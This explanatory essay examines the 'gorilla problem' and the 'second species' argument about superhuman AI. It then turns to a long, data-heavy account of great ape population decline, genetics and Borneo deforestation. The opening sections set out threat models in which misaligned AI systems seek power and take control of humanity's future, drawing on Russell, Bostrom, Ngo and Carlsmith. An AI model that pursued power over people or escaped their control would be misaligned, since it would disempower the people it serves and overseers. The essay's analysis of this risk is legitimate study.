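# The gorilla problem: what the fate of the great apes says about humans and superhuman AI

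## The gorilla problem and the apes it refers to

The gorilla problem is the question of whether humans can keep control of their future once they share the world with machines much more intelligent than they are. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, named it in 2019. Gorillas are far stronger than people, yet people decide whether gorillas have forests to live in. If a difference in mental ability explains this, machines with a large enough mental advantage over people might gain similar power over them.

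The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the comparison before it was called the gorilla problem, in the preface to *Superintelligence* (2014), the book that brought the subject to a wide readership. Other animals have stronger muscles or sharper claws, he writes, but humans have cleverer brains, and a modest advantage in general intelligence has compounded as each generation built on the last. The fate of the gorillas now depends more on humans than on the gorillas. In the same way, the fate of humans would come to depend on a superintelligence, meaning an AI that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all cognitive tasks. Bostrom grants that humans have one advantage, since they make the first move.

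Russell's version comes from the chapter "Overly Intelligent AI" in *Human Compatible* (2019). He writes that around ten million years ago, the ancestors of the modern gorilla accidentally started the lineage that led to humans, and that if gorillas could give an opinion on how this turned out for them, it would be very negative. Their species has "essentially no future beyond that which we deign to allow". He defines the gorilla problem as whether humans can maintain "their supremacy and autonomy" in a world with substantially more intelligent machines. Supremacy concerns who prevails when interests conflict, whereas autonomy concerns control over one's own life, including where to live, with whom, and how to breed and act. Transpolitica's *The Control Problem*, which reproduces the passage, uses the name as a synonym for the whole problem of controlling AI.

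The date in the passage is about right. Researchers who sequenced the gorilla genome in 2012 put the split between gorillas and the common ancestors of humans and chimpanzees at 8.5 to 12 million years ago, according to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The animals that lived before the split were ancestors of both humans and gorillas, and none of them chose for it to happen.

In a later essay, *If We Succeed* (2022), Russell reduces the reasoning to three steps: intelligence gives humans power over the world and other species; humans will build systems with superhuman intelligence; so humans face the problem of retaining power forever over entities far more powerful than themselves. He presents this as the thought behind Alan Turing's remark to an audience in Manchester in 1951 that people should at some stage expect the machines to take control. Russell's third step states a problem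 rather than a forecast like Turing's, and he believes that a different way of designing AI could solve it.

### The second species argument

Ngo (2020), in *AGI safety from first principles*, states the same worry without gorillas and calls it the "second species" argument. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can perform well across the whole range of cognitive tasks.) Ngo argues that humans control the world more than any other species does because they can coordinate complex societies and deploy advanced technology, and that AIs will eventually become better than humans at the tasks that maintain this control. If the AIs do not want to obey, humanity might become only the second most powerful "species" on Earth.

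Ngo, who named the argument, thinks this version plausible but vague, and breaks it into four claims: (1) people will build AIs much more intelligent than humans; (2) those AIs will be autonomous agents that pursue large-scale goals; (3) their goals will be misaligned, meaning aimed at outcomes people do not want; and (4) the AIs will gain control of humanity's future. At the end of the report he ranks his confidence in each claim, assuming the ones before it hold. He is most confident in the first, then the fourth, then the third, and least confident in the second. He adds that his arguments about the goals of such systems may rely too much on treating them like people.

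The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith uses chimpanzees instead of gorillas. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), he reports the argument that chimpanzees, given the choice, should have been careful about building humans, and judges it "suggestive, but far from airtight". In a 2024 essay, he reduces the second species argument to one premise, that AGIs would be like a second advanced species more powerful than humans, and the conclusion "That's scary." He calls this an intuition pump, a picture that makes a conclusion feel likely without proving it.

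The closest Carlsmith can get to proof is a longer argument in the 2021 report. It has six premises about the period up to 2070, none of which involves apes: (1) people will be able to build AI systems that plan and understand power; (2) they will have strong incentives to do so; (3) systems with safe objectives will be much harder to build than systems that merely look attractive to deploy; (4) some deployed systems will seek power over humans; (5) this will grow until it disempowers more or less all of humanity; and (6) this disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Carlsmith multiplied his rough probabilities for these premises and got about 5 percent, which he raised to more than 10 percent in May 2022.

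### The argument in steps

With the unstated steps filled in, the comparison with gorillas amounts to this:

1. Humans dominate the great apes. Human choices decide whether gorillas survive more than the gorillas' own choices do.
2. Humans owe this position to abilities of mind, and to what they have built with those abilities, rather than to strength of body.
3. People will probably build machines that exceed humans by a wide margin in the same abilities.
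4. Some of those machines will pursue goals that people failed to specify correctly and cannot reliably change afterwards.
5. Therefore such machines could come to dominate humans, and what happened to humans would then depend more on the machines' choices than on human ones.

Bostrom and Russell leave the fourth premise out of their short statements, although both discuss it at length elsewhere. The argument fails without it. A chess program plans better than any person within its game but dominates nobody, because it pursues nothing outside the game. Russell is concerned with highly competent machines pursuing objectives that people have specified imperfectly, so the premise doesn't require machines to develop desires of their own. The human situation differs most obviously from the gorillas' on this premise, because people design the machines, whereas no ape designed a human.

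The second premise is also disputed. Some people attribute human dominance to individual intelligence, others to cooperation in large groups and culture that accumulates over generations. Carlsmith points out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled the fate of mice, and that a single human without education or help would plausibly fare worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. Ngo adds that a relentless drive to survive and thrive mattered too. These are good reasons to doubt that greater raw intelligence is sufficient for dominance, and they are relevant to how soon and how easily a machine could become dominant. They don't undermine the first premise, because humans are in charge whatever the cause, and the argument can still hold as long as machines could acquire whatever put humans in charge. Carlsmith notes that artificial agents could also form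 groups and develop technology, so a cultural explanation does not obviously rule out their becoming dominant.

### Losing control, coming to harm, dying out

People who use the comparison often treat three claims as one: that humans would lose control of their future, that they would come to harm, and that they would die out. *The Doomsday Invention*, Khatchadourian's (2015) *New Yorker* profile of Bostrom, describes him comparing two primates, one that dominates the planet and one at the edge of annihilation. This puts dominance and near-extinction in the same sentence, as if one species' dominance brought about the other's near-extinction. Russell's 2019 article *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, based on his book, similarly mentions together the chimpanzees that survive only because people allow it and the species that people have already wiped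 out.

The comparison by itself supports only the first claim. Every gorilla population lives under human dominance, but some have fared better than others. Mountain gorillas have increased for decades under armed guard, while Grauer's gorillas, their nearest relatives, have declined steeply since the 1990s in the same part of Africa. Human dominance cannot explain this difference, because both populations live under it. The explanation has to come from what particular people wanted, what they did to get it, and whether anyone else intervened.

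The same goes for humans under a dominant AI. Concluding that loss of control would lead to harm requires a further premise about what the AI would pursue and how far humans would be in its way. Concluding that the harm would extend to extinction requires another, about how far the AI would go and whether anything would make it stop. Bostrom's book separates these steps. According to the publisher's summary, whether humanity survived would depend on the superintelligence's goals. Carlsmith also separates them, with one premise for disempowerment and another for catastrophe. A kind AI is at least conceivable, and estimating how likely one would be requires evidence about AIs rather than counts of gorillas.

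Loss of control may itself be a harm. Russell seems to think so, since he lists autonomy among the things humans would want to keep, and most people would probably agree. The first two claims would then overlap, but they would still be distinct, because a population that loses all say over its future may live well for a long time or be gone in thirty years. Either way, the population is exposed, because it has no means of its own to prevent what follows if the dominant party changes its mind or runs out of money or interest.

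### The great apes

Russell and Bostrom write about gorillas and Carlsmith about chimpanzees, but humans dominate all the great apes, and the larger group gives more cases to learn from. The great apes are gorillas, chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans. Humans belong to the same biological family, but the term excludes them here. Zoologists currently recognise seven species. There are two species of gorilla, the western and the eastern, each with two subspecies. Chimpanzees are a single species with four subspecies. Bonobos, which are closely related to chimpanzees, are also a single species and live only south of the Congo River. There are three species of orangutan, one on Borneo and two on Sumatra. Gorillas, chimpanzees and bonobos live in equatorial Africa, and orangutans live in Indonesia and Malaysia.

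The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) keeps the Red List, the standard register of extinction risk. Its most serious category for species that still live in the wild is Critically Endangered, followed by Endangered. The chimpanzee statuses below come from *Concerted conservation actions to support chimpanzee cultures* (Wessling, Whiten and colleagues, 2025). The population figures come from IUCN assessments and range-wide surveys, and the year given with each figure is when the estimate was made or published.

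| Ape | Where it lives | Estimated number (year) | Red List status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western lowland gorilla | Cameroon, Gabon, Republic of the Congo and neighbours | about 316,000 (2018) | Critically Endangered |
| Cross River gorilla | Border of Nigeria and Cameroon | under 300 (2014) | Critically Endangered |
| Grauer's gorilla | Eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo | about 6,800 (2021) | Critically Endangered |
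| Mountain gorilla | Rwanda, Uganda, eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo | 1,063 (2018) | Endangered |
| Western chimpanzee | West Africa, from Senegal to Ghana | about 53,000 (2019) | Critically Endangered |
| Nigeria–Cameroon chimpanzee | Nigeria and western Cameroon | under 10,000 (2016) | Endangered |
| Central chimpanzee | Southern Cameroon to the Congo River | about 129,000 (2013) | Endangered |
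| Eastern chimpanzee | Northern and eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo to Uganda and Tanzania | 181,000–256,000 (2010) | Endangered |
| Bonobo | Democratic Republic of the Congo | at least 15,000–20,000 (2012) | Endangered |
| Bornean orangutan | Borneo (Indonesia and Malaysia) | about 105,000 (2012); about 57,000 (2016) | Critically Endangered |
| Sumatran orangutan | Northern Sumatra | about 13,800 (2016) | Critically Endangered |
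| Tapanuli orangutan | One upland forest in North Sumatra | under 800 (2016) | Critically Endangered |

Most of these numbers are rough. Surveyors rarely see the animals, so they count sleeping nests along straight lines through the forest and extrapolate. The two figures for Bornean orangutans rest on different methods, so the gap between them does not mean that half the animals died in four years. The counts for mountain gorillas are more exact because so few live in such a small area that teams can come close to counting them one by one.

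The populations in the table total somewhat under a million animals, or one great ape for every nine or ten thousand people. Chimpanzees and western lowland gorillas account for more than four-fifths of them. Even chimpanzees have declined, from one to two million historically to fewer than 460,000 today, according to Wessling and colleagues, who also report that they have disappeared from at least three countries.

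The Red List classifies species by how fast they are declining as well as by how many are left. Western lowland gorillas are Critically Endangered because they are declining fast, though 316,000 remain. Mountain gorillas number only 1,063 but are increasing, so they are in the less severe category of Endangered. A species qualifies as Critically Endangered if it loses, or assessors expect it to lose, at least 80 percent of its population over three generations, about 65 years for gorillas. The threshold for Endangered is 50 percent.

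### Why a few extra deaths matter

A loss of 80 percent over 65 years comes to about 2.4 percent a year. Many animals could make up losses of that size, but great apes have almost no capacity to do so. A female white-tailed deer, by contrast, can breed by the age of two and often has twins every year, so hunters can take a good share of a herd each autumn without shrinking it.

A female mountain gorilla has her first infant at about ten, and then one roughly every four years. Wild chimpanzees first give birth at about thirteen or fourteen, and then every five or six years. Orangutans first give birth at about fifteen, and then every seven or eight years, the longest interval of any land mammal. A chimpanzee who first gives birth at fourteen and lives to forty will have about five infants, some of which will die before they can breed.

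The consequence is easy to work out. Take 100 chimpanzees, of which 33 are adult females, and let each female give birth every 5.5 years. The group then has 33 ÷ 5.5 = 6 births a year. Suppose that five animals a year die of age, illness, accidents and fights. (The death rate is an assumption, chosen to give the slow growth that an undisturbed population can manage.) The yearly change is births minus natural deaths minus any extra deaths that people cause:

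6 − 5 − 0 = +1

With no extra deaths, the population grows by 1 percent a year. Now let people cause three more deaths a year, perhaps from snares or a disease that a visitor carries in:

6 − 5 − 3 = −2

A population of 1,000 that grows by 1 percent a year reaches about 1,640 after fifty years. If it shrinks by 2 percent a year instead, it halves every 34 years and falls to about 360 after fifty. Three extra deaths per hundred animals each year account for the difference.

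With the same proportion of adult females, a mountain gorilla population would have about eight births a year per hundred animals and could withstand three extra deaths a year before it stopped growing. An orangutan population, with one birth per female every 7.5 years, would have only 4.4 births. It can grow only because adults in undisturbed forest rarely die, and one or two extra deaths a year per hundred animals are enough to make it shrink.

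The real situation is usually worse than this sum indicates, because all deaths count equally in it. When a breeding female dies, the population also loses every infant she would have had, and any infant she is still nursing will generally die too. A daughter may need ten years or more to take her place. The decline is also hard to detect as it happens. A population shrinking by 2 percent a year loses about 18 percent in a decade, which a nest survey with a wide margin of error can easily miss.

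This arithmetic matters for the comparison with AI because it shows that the apes can disappear without anyone wanting them gone or killing many of them at once. A small, steady addition to the death rate is enough if it lasts for a few decades, and people can cause it while pursuing unrelated goals. Rescue is also possible, at least on paper, because preventing those few deaths would reverse the decline.

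Population counts measure only part of what the apes stand to lose. Chimpanzee groups have their own traditions, which the young learn from their elders, and researchers have identified more than 40 variants of tool use that are probably cultural. Wessling and colleagues report that human pressure reduces this variety. A population can therefore lose some of its skills even if its size stays the same.

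The histories of ape populations differ in four ways that matter for the gorilla problem: when the harm came relative to the growth of human power, whether people intended it, what stopped it where it did stop, and how the surviving apes live now.

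## When great ape numbers fell, and how that compares with the growth of human power

If humans dominate the apes because of their minds, the apes might have started losing ground when people first had modern minds, long before there were rifles or chainsaws. The oldest fossils that most researchers assign to *Homo sapiens* are about 300,000 years old. By about 100,000 years ago, people in Africa were making ornaments and engraving patterns, which archaeologists take as signs of modern thinking. They disagree about whether these abilities came gradually or suddenly, but few put them later than 50,000 years ago.

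Large numbers of people came much later. Only a few million lived on Earth when farming began, perhaps not many more than the great apes of the time. There were about 1.6 billion in 1900, and there are more than 8 billion now. The main dates, many of them rough, are these:

| When | People | Great apes |
|---|---|---|
| 8.5–12 million years ago | The human and chimpanzee line separates from the gorilla line | Common ancestors of all three |
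| 295,000–215,000 years ago | Early *Homo sapiens* in Africa | The giant ape *Gigantopithecus* dies out in China |
| About 100,000 years ago | Ornaments and engravings in Africa | Eastern gorillas begin a long decline |
| 73,000–63,000 years ago | Modern humans on Sumatra | Orangutans live from southern China to Java |
| 24,000–12,000 years ago | Hunters with projectile weapons; coldest phase of the last ice age | Orangutans retreat to Borneo and Sumatra |
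| 12,000–2,500 years ago | Farming begins and spreads | Grauer's gorillas increase |
| 2,000–200 years ago | Farming and trade in forest products on Borneo | Bornean orangutans decline |
| 1850–1950 | Firearms, colonial rule, collectors | Travellers on Borneo meet fewer and fewer orangutans |
| Since 1950 | Industrial logging, mining and plantations | Steep declines in most populations |

### How researchers estimate numbers that nobody counted

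Nobody surveyed great apes across whole countries before the second half of the twentieth century, so researchers have to infer all earlier numbers. Fossils show where apes lived but not how many there were, and their dates can be uncertain. At the Lang Trang caves in Vietnam, which contain orangutan teeth, the mix of animal species suggests an age of about 80,000 years, whereas physical dating gives a range of 146,000 to 480,000 years, according to *Geometric morphometrics and paleoproteomics enlighten the paleodiversity of Pongo*. Almost no gorilla or chimpanzee fossils are known, so for Africa researchers rely mostly on genes.

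The usual genetic measure is effective population size. Ferreira da Silva, Borges and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating the Effective Population Size Across Space and Time*, define it as the size of an idealised population in which chance would change the genes as fast as it does in the real one. In the simplest idealised population, mating is random and numbers stay constant. Real animals don't live like that, and the effective size is usually well below the head count. Unequal breeding is one reason. With M breeding males and F breeding females, the effective size is

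4 × M × F ÷ (M + F)

If 10 male gorillas father all the infants of 50 females, these 60 animals have an effective population size of only about 33. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues estimate that the western chimpanzees of Guinea-Bissau have a current effective size close to 500. Their head count was estimated at about 1,900 (range 900 to 6,100) in an earlier model.

Geneticists can also estimate effective sizes in the distant past, even from a single animal. Every animal has two copies of most of its DNA, one from each parent. The more the copies differ at a given place in the DNA, the longer ago their common ancestor lived. Two copies in a small population are likely to share an ancestor within a few generations, so a cluster of shared ancestors in one period suggests that the population was small then.

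A population of constant size can produce the same pattern if it lives in groups that rarely exchange members. Two copies from the same group will often share a recent ancestor within it, but if one copy arrived with a migrant, their common ancestor may be very old. An analyst who assumes that the animals all mix freely will then infer that a large population recently collapsed. The dates are also uncertain because these methods count in generations, and assuming longer generations gives earlier dates.

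Museum specimens avoid some of this, because their labels usually give a place and a year. Researchers can compare the DNA of a gorilla shot in 1920 with that of a living one without modelling what happened in between. But the samples are small, collectors took what they could reach, and few specimens are much more than a century old.

### Gorillas and chimpanzees over the last 100,000 years

*Historical Genomes Reveal the Genomic Consequences of Recent Population Decline* (van der Valk, Díez-del-Molino and colleagues, 2019) summarises genetic work indicating that eastern gorillas declined for most of the last 100,000 years. The decline began at about the time of the early ornaments, which might suggest that clever humans were already harming gorillas. But Grauer's gorillas increased and spread after they separated from mountain gorillas around 10,000 years ago. *Significant loss of mitochondrial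 diversity within the last century* dates this growth to between 7,500 and 2,500 years ago, when forest was expanding in central Africa. People had had modern minds for tens of thousands of years by then, and the amount of forest apparently mattered more to the gorillas than the people did.

The chimpanzee evidence is harder to interpret. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues found signs of a large ancestral population of western chimpanzees until 10,000 to 15,000 years ago, around the end of the last ice age. After that, the number of breeding animals fell from about 10,000 to between 1,000 and 6,000, or the populations lost contact with one another, or both. Genomes alone cannot show whether people contributed.

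Changes within the last century are much easier to see. Van der Valk and colleagues sequenced the genomes of seven Grauer's gorillas and four mountain gorillas from museum specimens collected between 1910 and 1962, and compared them with modern genomes. Each gorilla has two copies of its DNA, and in modern Grauer's gorillas these differed at about 20 percent fewer places than in the museum specimens. Harmful mutations had also become more common in Grauer's gorillas, including some in genes connected with immunity. In mountain gorillas, the number of differences between the two copies fell by only 3 percent, which could easily be chance.

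A loss of 20 percent is surprisingly large for such a short time, about four or five gorilla generations. In a single population that mixes freely, the share of diversity lost in each generation is

1 ÷ (2 × effective size)

so a 20 percent loss in five generations would require an effective size of only about eleven. Thousands of Grauer's gorillas were alive throughout, so a fall in total numbers can't be the whole explanation. It is more likely that the gorillas became isolated in small groups and bred with relatives. Van der Valk and colleagues did find more of the long stretches of identical DNA that result from recent inbreeding. They connect the damage with the collapse of the last few decades, but a single gorilla generation takes about twenty years. Some of the isolation therefore probably began earlier in the twentieth century.

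A small population isn't necessarily one that people have recently reduced. Mountain gorillas, for example, had probably already been few for about 10,000 years. Van der Valk and colleagues suggest that natural selection removed many of their harmful mutations over that time, and that their quick recovery in recent decades also limited the genetic damage.

### An ape that died out without human help

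*Gigantopithecus blacki*, the largest known ape, was about three metres tall and lived in southern China. *The demise of the giant ape Gigantopithecus blacki* (Zhang, Westaway and colleagues, 2024) uses 157 dates from 22 caves to show that the species died out between 295,000 and 215,000 years ago. Only half of the caves contained its remains, so the researchers could date its absence as well as its presence.

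Pollen from the caves shows that the forest had become more open and seasonal. Earlier *Gigantopithecus* teeth have distinct chemical bands, which suggest a varied diet and regular access to water. The bands are blurred in teeth from around the time of the extinction, and Zhang and colleagues interpret this as a sign of poor food and chronic stress. An extinct orangutan, *Pongo weidenreichi*, lived in the same region but was much less stressed by the change. It was smaller and more mobile, and could switch to other foods more easily.

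Zhang and colleagues found no evidence that earlier human species were involved. Such evidence might be hard to find, because the ape's only known remains are four jaws and almost 2,000 teeth. Still, the change in the forest is enough to explain the extinction, and as far as anyone knows, modern humans had not yet reached China. So apes can disappear without human help, and the presence of people at the time of a loss is not enough to explain it.

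### Why orangutans disappeared from mainland Asia

The best evidence that people reduced an ape population long before industry comes from orangutans. In the late Pleistocene, from 126,000 to 12,000 years ago, they lived from about 30 degrees north in southern China (*Rewilding the tropics, and other conservation translocations strategies*) to Java in the south. By the end of that period they remained only on Borneo and Sumatra, about 20 percent of their original range (Spehar, Sheil and colleagues, 2018, *Orangutans venture out of the rainforest and into the Anthropocene*).

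Some researchers blame the climate. Between 24,000 and 18,000 years ago, the last ice age was at its coldest, and savanna replaced much of the region's closed forest. Orangutans are large and prefer fruit, so they may have coped less well than gibbons and macaques, which survived over much wider areas. By the time the forest grew back, the sea had risen and orangutans could not return to places such as the Malay Peninsula. At Batu Caves in Malaysia and Punung in Java, orangutans disappear from the fossil record after the vegetation becomes more open.

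Spehar and colleagues object that orangutans had survived several earlier ice ages with similar effects on the forest. Fossil sites show that they lived in partly open country as well as dense forest. At Niah Cave on Borneo, the vegetation changed back and forth many times over 50,000 years, but orangutans disappeared only in the last 12,000. Modern orangutans often eat a wider range of foods than the gibbons that live alongside them, so it is odd that a food shortage hit them so much harder.

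Hunting could explain the difference. Orangutans are slow, conspicuous and easy to shoot, and people at Niah were hunting them perhaps 45,000 years ago. Orangutans also breed so slowly that even light hunting would have reduced their numbers. Spehar and colleagues also compare the ratio of orangutans to other primates at fossil sites and in modern forests, and conclude that orangutans became much rarer relative to monkeys and gibbons. This comparison is weak because it sets counts of teeth and skulls against densities of living animals, and because the error margin on the fossil ratio of orangutans to monkeys is about six times the ratio itself.

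The timing of the decline counts against the hunting explanation. The oldest human remains from the islands of Southeast Asia are about 63,000 to 73,000 years old, according to *Oxygen isotopes in orangutan teeth reveal recent and ancient climate variation*, and come from a Sumatran cave that also contains orangutan teeth. Spehar and colleagues date the steep decline to around 20,000 years ago in a summary for general readers at UW Oshkosh, Spehar's university. By then, people and orangutans had shared the region for at least 40,000 years. The researchers compare the decline to the loss of New Zealand's moas, but that is a poor parallel because the moas died out within a thousand years of human arrival.

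Spehar and colleagues explain the delay by technology, because the declines coincide with the appearance of projectile weapons and, later, of blowguns and guns. This is plausible, but the steep decline also coincides with the coldest part of the ice age, so we can't tell from the dates alone whether technology or climate caused it. The strongest evidence for a human role seems to be that orangutans survived earlier ice ages, which suggests that something new made the last one worse. Most likely the climate broke up the forest and hunters then wiped out the orangutans in the fragments. Spehar and colleagues accept that climate probably had some effect.

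### Borneo before the loggers

Even on Borneo, orangutans were declining before industrial logging. *Effective Population Size Dynamics and the Demographic Collapse of Bornean Orang-Utans* (Sharma, Arora and colleagues, 2012) analysed 12 genetic markers in 126 orangutans from six sites. It used the date the decline began to compare four possible causes: climate change (before 40,000 years ago), hunter-gatherers (after 40,000 years ago), farmers (from about 5,000 years ago) and commercial use of the forest (in the last 200 years).

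Every site showed a decline, and the timing best matched the period of the farmers, particularly the last 2,000 years. The typical estimate of effective population size at a single site fell from about 6,000 or 7,000 to between 60 and 200. Because separation between populations can look like a collapse, Sharma and colleagues repeated the analysis with animals pooled from several sites. They still found a decline, though a smaller one.

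The dates are less certain. The central estimates for the start of the decline ranged from about 360 to 1,500 years ago assuming a generation of 8 years, and from about 1,200 to 4,700 years ago assuming 25 years, which agrees better with field observations. The method also assumes a single decline. If hunters reduced the orangutans long ago and loggers reduced them again recently, it may give a date between the two declines. *Genetic Signature of Anthropogenic Population Collapse in Orang-utans* (Goossens, Chikhi and colleagues, 2006), an earlier study of one region, had found a collapse recent enough to blame on deforestation.

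Travellers' records provide a separate check. The naturalist Alfred Russel Wallace easily collected 29 orangutans on Borneo in 1855, and the zoologist Emil Selenka obtained about 400 between 1892 and 1895. Meijaard, Welsh and colleagues (2010), in *Declining Orangutan Encounter Rates from Wallace to the Present*, gathered records of 77 expeditions and surveys, and used the 59 for which they knew the party size. They left out badly damaged forest and allowed for the length of each trip. Their model estimates that travellers encountered about one orangutan every two days in 1850 and one every thirteen days in 2005, a sixfold drop, or about 1.2 percent a year.

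Changes in survey methods probably explain part of that drop. Modern surveyors often look for nests rather than animals, and when Meijaard and colleagues used only surveys that searched quietly for the orangutans themselves, the recent encounter rate was about twice as high, which would make the drop since 1850 closer to threefold. The drop also applies only to expeditions that met at least one orangutan, as the chance of meeting any did not clearly fall. Orangutans may also have become shyer, though Meijaard and colleagues doubt that this could explain the whole change.

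They think hunting fits the pattern best, because the decline began about 120 years before large-scale deforestation. Nomadic hunters had already emptied many upland forests, while swamps remained a refuge until people began to exploit them commercially in the nineteenth century. The end of head-hunting may have increased the hunting of orangutans. Fear of raiding parties had kept hunters out of large areas, and once colonial governments suppressed head-hunting, hunters could travel much further from their villages. Some people also reportedly took orangutan skulls as trophies in place of human ones.

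Foreign demand for forest products is older still. In eastern Sabah, in Malaysian Borneo, trade with China and other countries flourished from the fifteenth century, according to *Recent Surveys in the Forests of Ulu Segama Malua, Sabah, Malaysia*. Traders wanted rhinoceros horn and birds' nests rather than orangutans, but the trade gave people a reason to go into the forest. *The historical range and drivers of decline of the Tapanuli orangutan* concludes that many orangutan populations on Sumatra disappeared while forest was still extensive, before commercial logging began in the 1970s.

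### How firm the twentieth-century totals are

The best-known figures for the apes' losses are among the least certain. Wessling and colleagues take their historical figure of 1 to 2 million chimpanzees from an earlier work, and give neither a date nor a method for it. A fall to today's 460,000 would be a loss of 54 percent from 1 million, or 77 percent from 2 million. If the lower figure is roughly right, at least half of the chimpanzees have probably gone, but that figure does not seem to be based on a count.

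Goossens and colleagues repeat, with signs of doubt, a similar and common estimate that orangutans fell from about 315,000 around 1900 to about 27,000 in 1997. Estimates for Borneo alone from 2012 and 2016 are two to four times the 1997 figure. Orangutans breed far too slowly to have increased that fast, so the 1997 figure must have been much too low. The figure for 1900 could also be too low. Researchers who estimate past numbers by multiplying the old forest area by present densities will get too low a total if hunters have thinned out the apes in forest that is still standing.

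### How long the harm took to come

Great ape numbers did not fall soon after humans gained their advantage in intelligence. Even on mainland Asia, where the evidence for early harm is strongest, orangutans lived alongside modern humans for about 40,000 years before their steepest decline. In Africa, Grauer's gorillas were increasing in number within the last 10,000 years. African apes had evolved alongside humans and may have been warier of them, which could explain why they held out longer, but not the timing of their decline.

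The evidence better supports the view that most of the harm came late, as human populations grew and people gained new tools and markets. The harm didn't always require industry, since weapons, trade and safer travel were probably enough to reduce the number of orangutans in Borneo. Logging, mining and plantations then added to the damage by destroying the forest as well as the animals in it.

A long period of coexistence would be good evidence of safety if harm had come as soon as people became more intelligent than apes, but it is weak evidence if intelligence does harm mainly through what intelligent beings accumulate. Grauer's gorillas were probably increasing in number 5,000 years ago. The people living near them had the same brains as people today, but lacked guns, distant buyers and a population in the billions.

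There is also no reason to expect the delay to be the same length in other cases. It lasted tens of thousands of years for people because their population grew slowly and inventions depended on earlier ones. Population growth later became much faster, and the number of people has multiplied by five since 1900, which is only about six gorilla generations. Anything that multiplied or improved its tools faster than people did, as AI systems might, could have a much shorter delay.

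## Bornean orangutans: forest cleared for timber and palm oil

Orangutans on Borneo were already declining when industrial loggers arrived and made the problem larger. Between 1973 and 2010 the island lost about 30 percent of its forest according to Science News' *In Borneo, hunting emerges as a key threat to endangered orangutans*, or 39 percent according to *Changes to Sabah's orangutan population in recent times*. Most of the orangutans live in Kalimantan, the Indonesian part of the island, and the rest in the Malaysian states of Sabah and Sarawak. The usual explanation for the decline, that people cleared the forest for timber and palm oil, is partly right, but the largest survey suggests that clearance itself removed a surprisingly small share of the animals.

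### From logging road to oil palm

Companies usually convert a forest in stages, over years or decades. Loggers build roads into it and take the most valuable trees, a practice called selective logging. Much of the canopy remains, and orangutans can often go on living there. But the roads let in hunters, miners and settlers.

Logging also makes fire more likely. Intact rainforest is usually too damp to burn, but gaps in the canopy let the sun dry the forest floor. The risk is worst on peat, the deep layer of waterlogged plant remains under many lowland forests. Companies dig canals to drain it for planting, and dry peat can burn underground for weeks.

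In the last stage, a company with a government concession fells the remaining trees and plants oil palm, or acacia for paper pulp. In West Kalimantan, the pulpwood company PT Mayawana Persada cleared 14,000 hectares between January and August 2023, 13,000 of them orangutan habitat, according to EastMojo's *Deforestation surges in hotspot of critically endangered Bornean orangutans* (2023). The concession borders a national park with an estimated 2,500 orangutans.

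Orangutans that escape the machines need somewhere else to live, but the neighbouring forest generally has orangutans already, and the same amount of fruit must then feed more animals. Females with young are worst off because they range over smaller areas than males and tend to stay put. Some hungry orangutans enter orchards and plantations, where farmers chase them off, call a rescue team or shoot them. If a farmer shoots a mother, someone may keep her infant or sell it as a pet, and some of these infants end up in rescue centres.

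Fires in 2026 drove many animals out of the forest at once. Rescuers had evacuated at least 121 orangutans across Kalimantan by 29 October, according to a report by environmental groups described in The Straits Times' *Fires in Singapore-linked firm's 3,500ha Borneo oil palm plantation hit orang utan*. The danger will probably continue after the smoke clears. After the 2015 fires, fruit remained very scarce at one study site for more than 33 months.

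The campaign group Geopix classed 42.8 million hectares as affected by the fires in Kalimantan and found that 60 percent of this area was orangutan habitat, according to Down To Earth's *Wildfires ravage 60% of Bornean orangutan habitat in Kalimantan, warns conservation group* (2026). Kalimantan covers only 53 million hectares, so "affected" can't mean burned. The Rakyat Post's *Haze Affects 60% Of Orangutan Habitats, Borneo Wildlife Faces Water Shortage* (2026) reports that the fires destroyed about 60 percent of the Bornean orangutan's range, which is almost certainly a misreading of Geopix's figure. Nobody can say how many orangutans died without a new survey, which conservationists have called for.

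### How many disappeared between 1999 and 2015

The best-known estimate of the losses comes from Voigt, Wich and colleagues (2018), in *Global demand for natural resources eliminated more than 100,000 Bornean orangutans*. They combined nest surveys from across the island, made on foot and by helicopter, with a total of 36,555 nests. The standard way to turn nests into animals is

orangutans per km² = nests per km² ÷ (share of animals that build nests × nests each builds per day × days a nest lasts)

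Suppose there are 300 nests per square kilometre, nine in ten orangutans build nests (infants share their mother's), each builder makes 1.1 nests a day, and a nest lasts 300 days. The density is then 300 ÷ (0.9 × 1.1 × 300), or about one orangutan per square kilometre. If nests lasted only 150 days, the same count would mean about two orangutans per square kilometre.

Surveyors found 22.5 nests per kilometre in 1999 and 10.1 in 2015. If the number of orangutans had not fallen, nests would have had to disappear about twice as fast by 2015 as in 1999 to explain the drop. Voigt and colleagues had records of how long more than a thousand nests lasted, and found no sign of such a change.

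The surveys covered only 1,234 square kilometres, so the researchers used a statistical model to estimate orangutan density in the rest of the range. The model related density to the year, the climate, the type of forest, the number of people nearby and the estimated amount of hunting. The estimated loss was 148,500 orangutans in sixteen years, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 48,100 to 252,300. Even the lower bound would mean an average loss of about 3,000 orangutans a year.

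It is much more certain that the population declined than by how much. Voigt told Valley News that some experts doubted there had been so many orangutans in 1999. *First integrative trend analysis for a great ape species in Borneo* used another model and estimated that density fell by 25 percent over ten years. At that rate the population would have shrunk by about 37 percent in sixteen years, whereas Voigt and colleagues' figures imply that it shrank by more than half.

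Voigt and colleagues also used satellite maps to find out what had happened to the land where the orangutans disappeared. The last row below is the total minus the first two rows.

| Land in 1999–2015 | Orangutans lost | Share of total loss |
|---|---|---|
| Cleared or turned into plantations | about 14,000 | 9% |
| Primary or selectively logged forest, still standing | about 100,000 | 67% |
| Other land, including regrowth and older plantations | about 34,500 | 23% |

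In Kalimantan and Sabah, land that companies cleared or planted lost 63 to 75 percent of its orangutans, while standing forest lost around half. But only about 20,000 orangutans had lived on the cleared land, judging from a loss of 14,000 at those rates, compared with some 190,000 in the forest that remained. In the early years, companies mostly planted on degraded land with few orangutans left. They converted much more forest after 2005, so clearance may account for a larger share of the losses since then.

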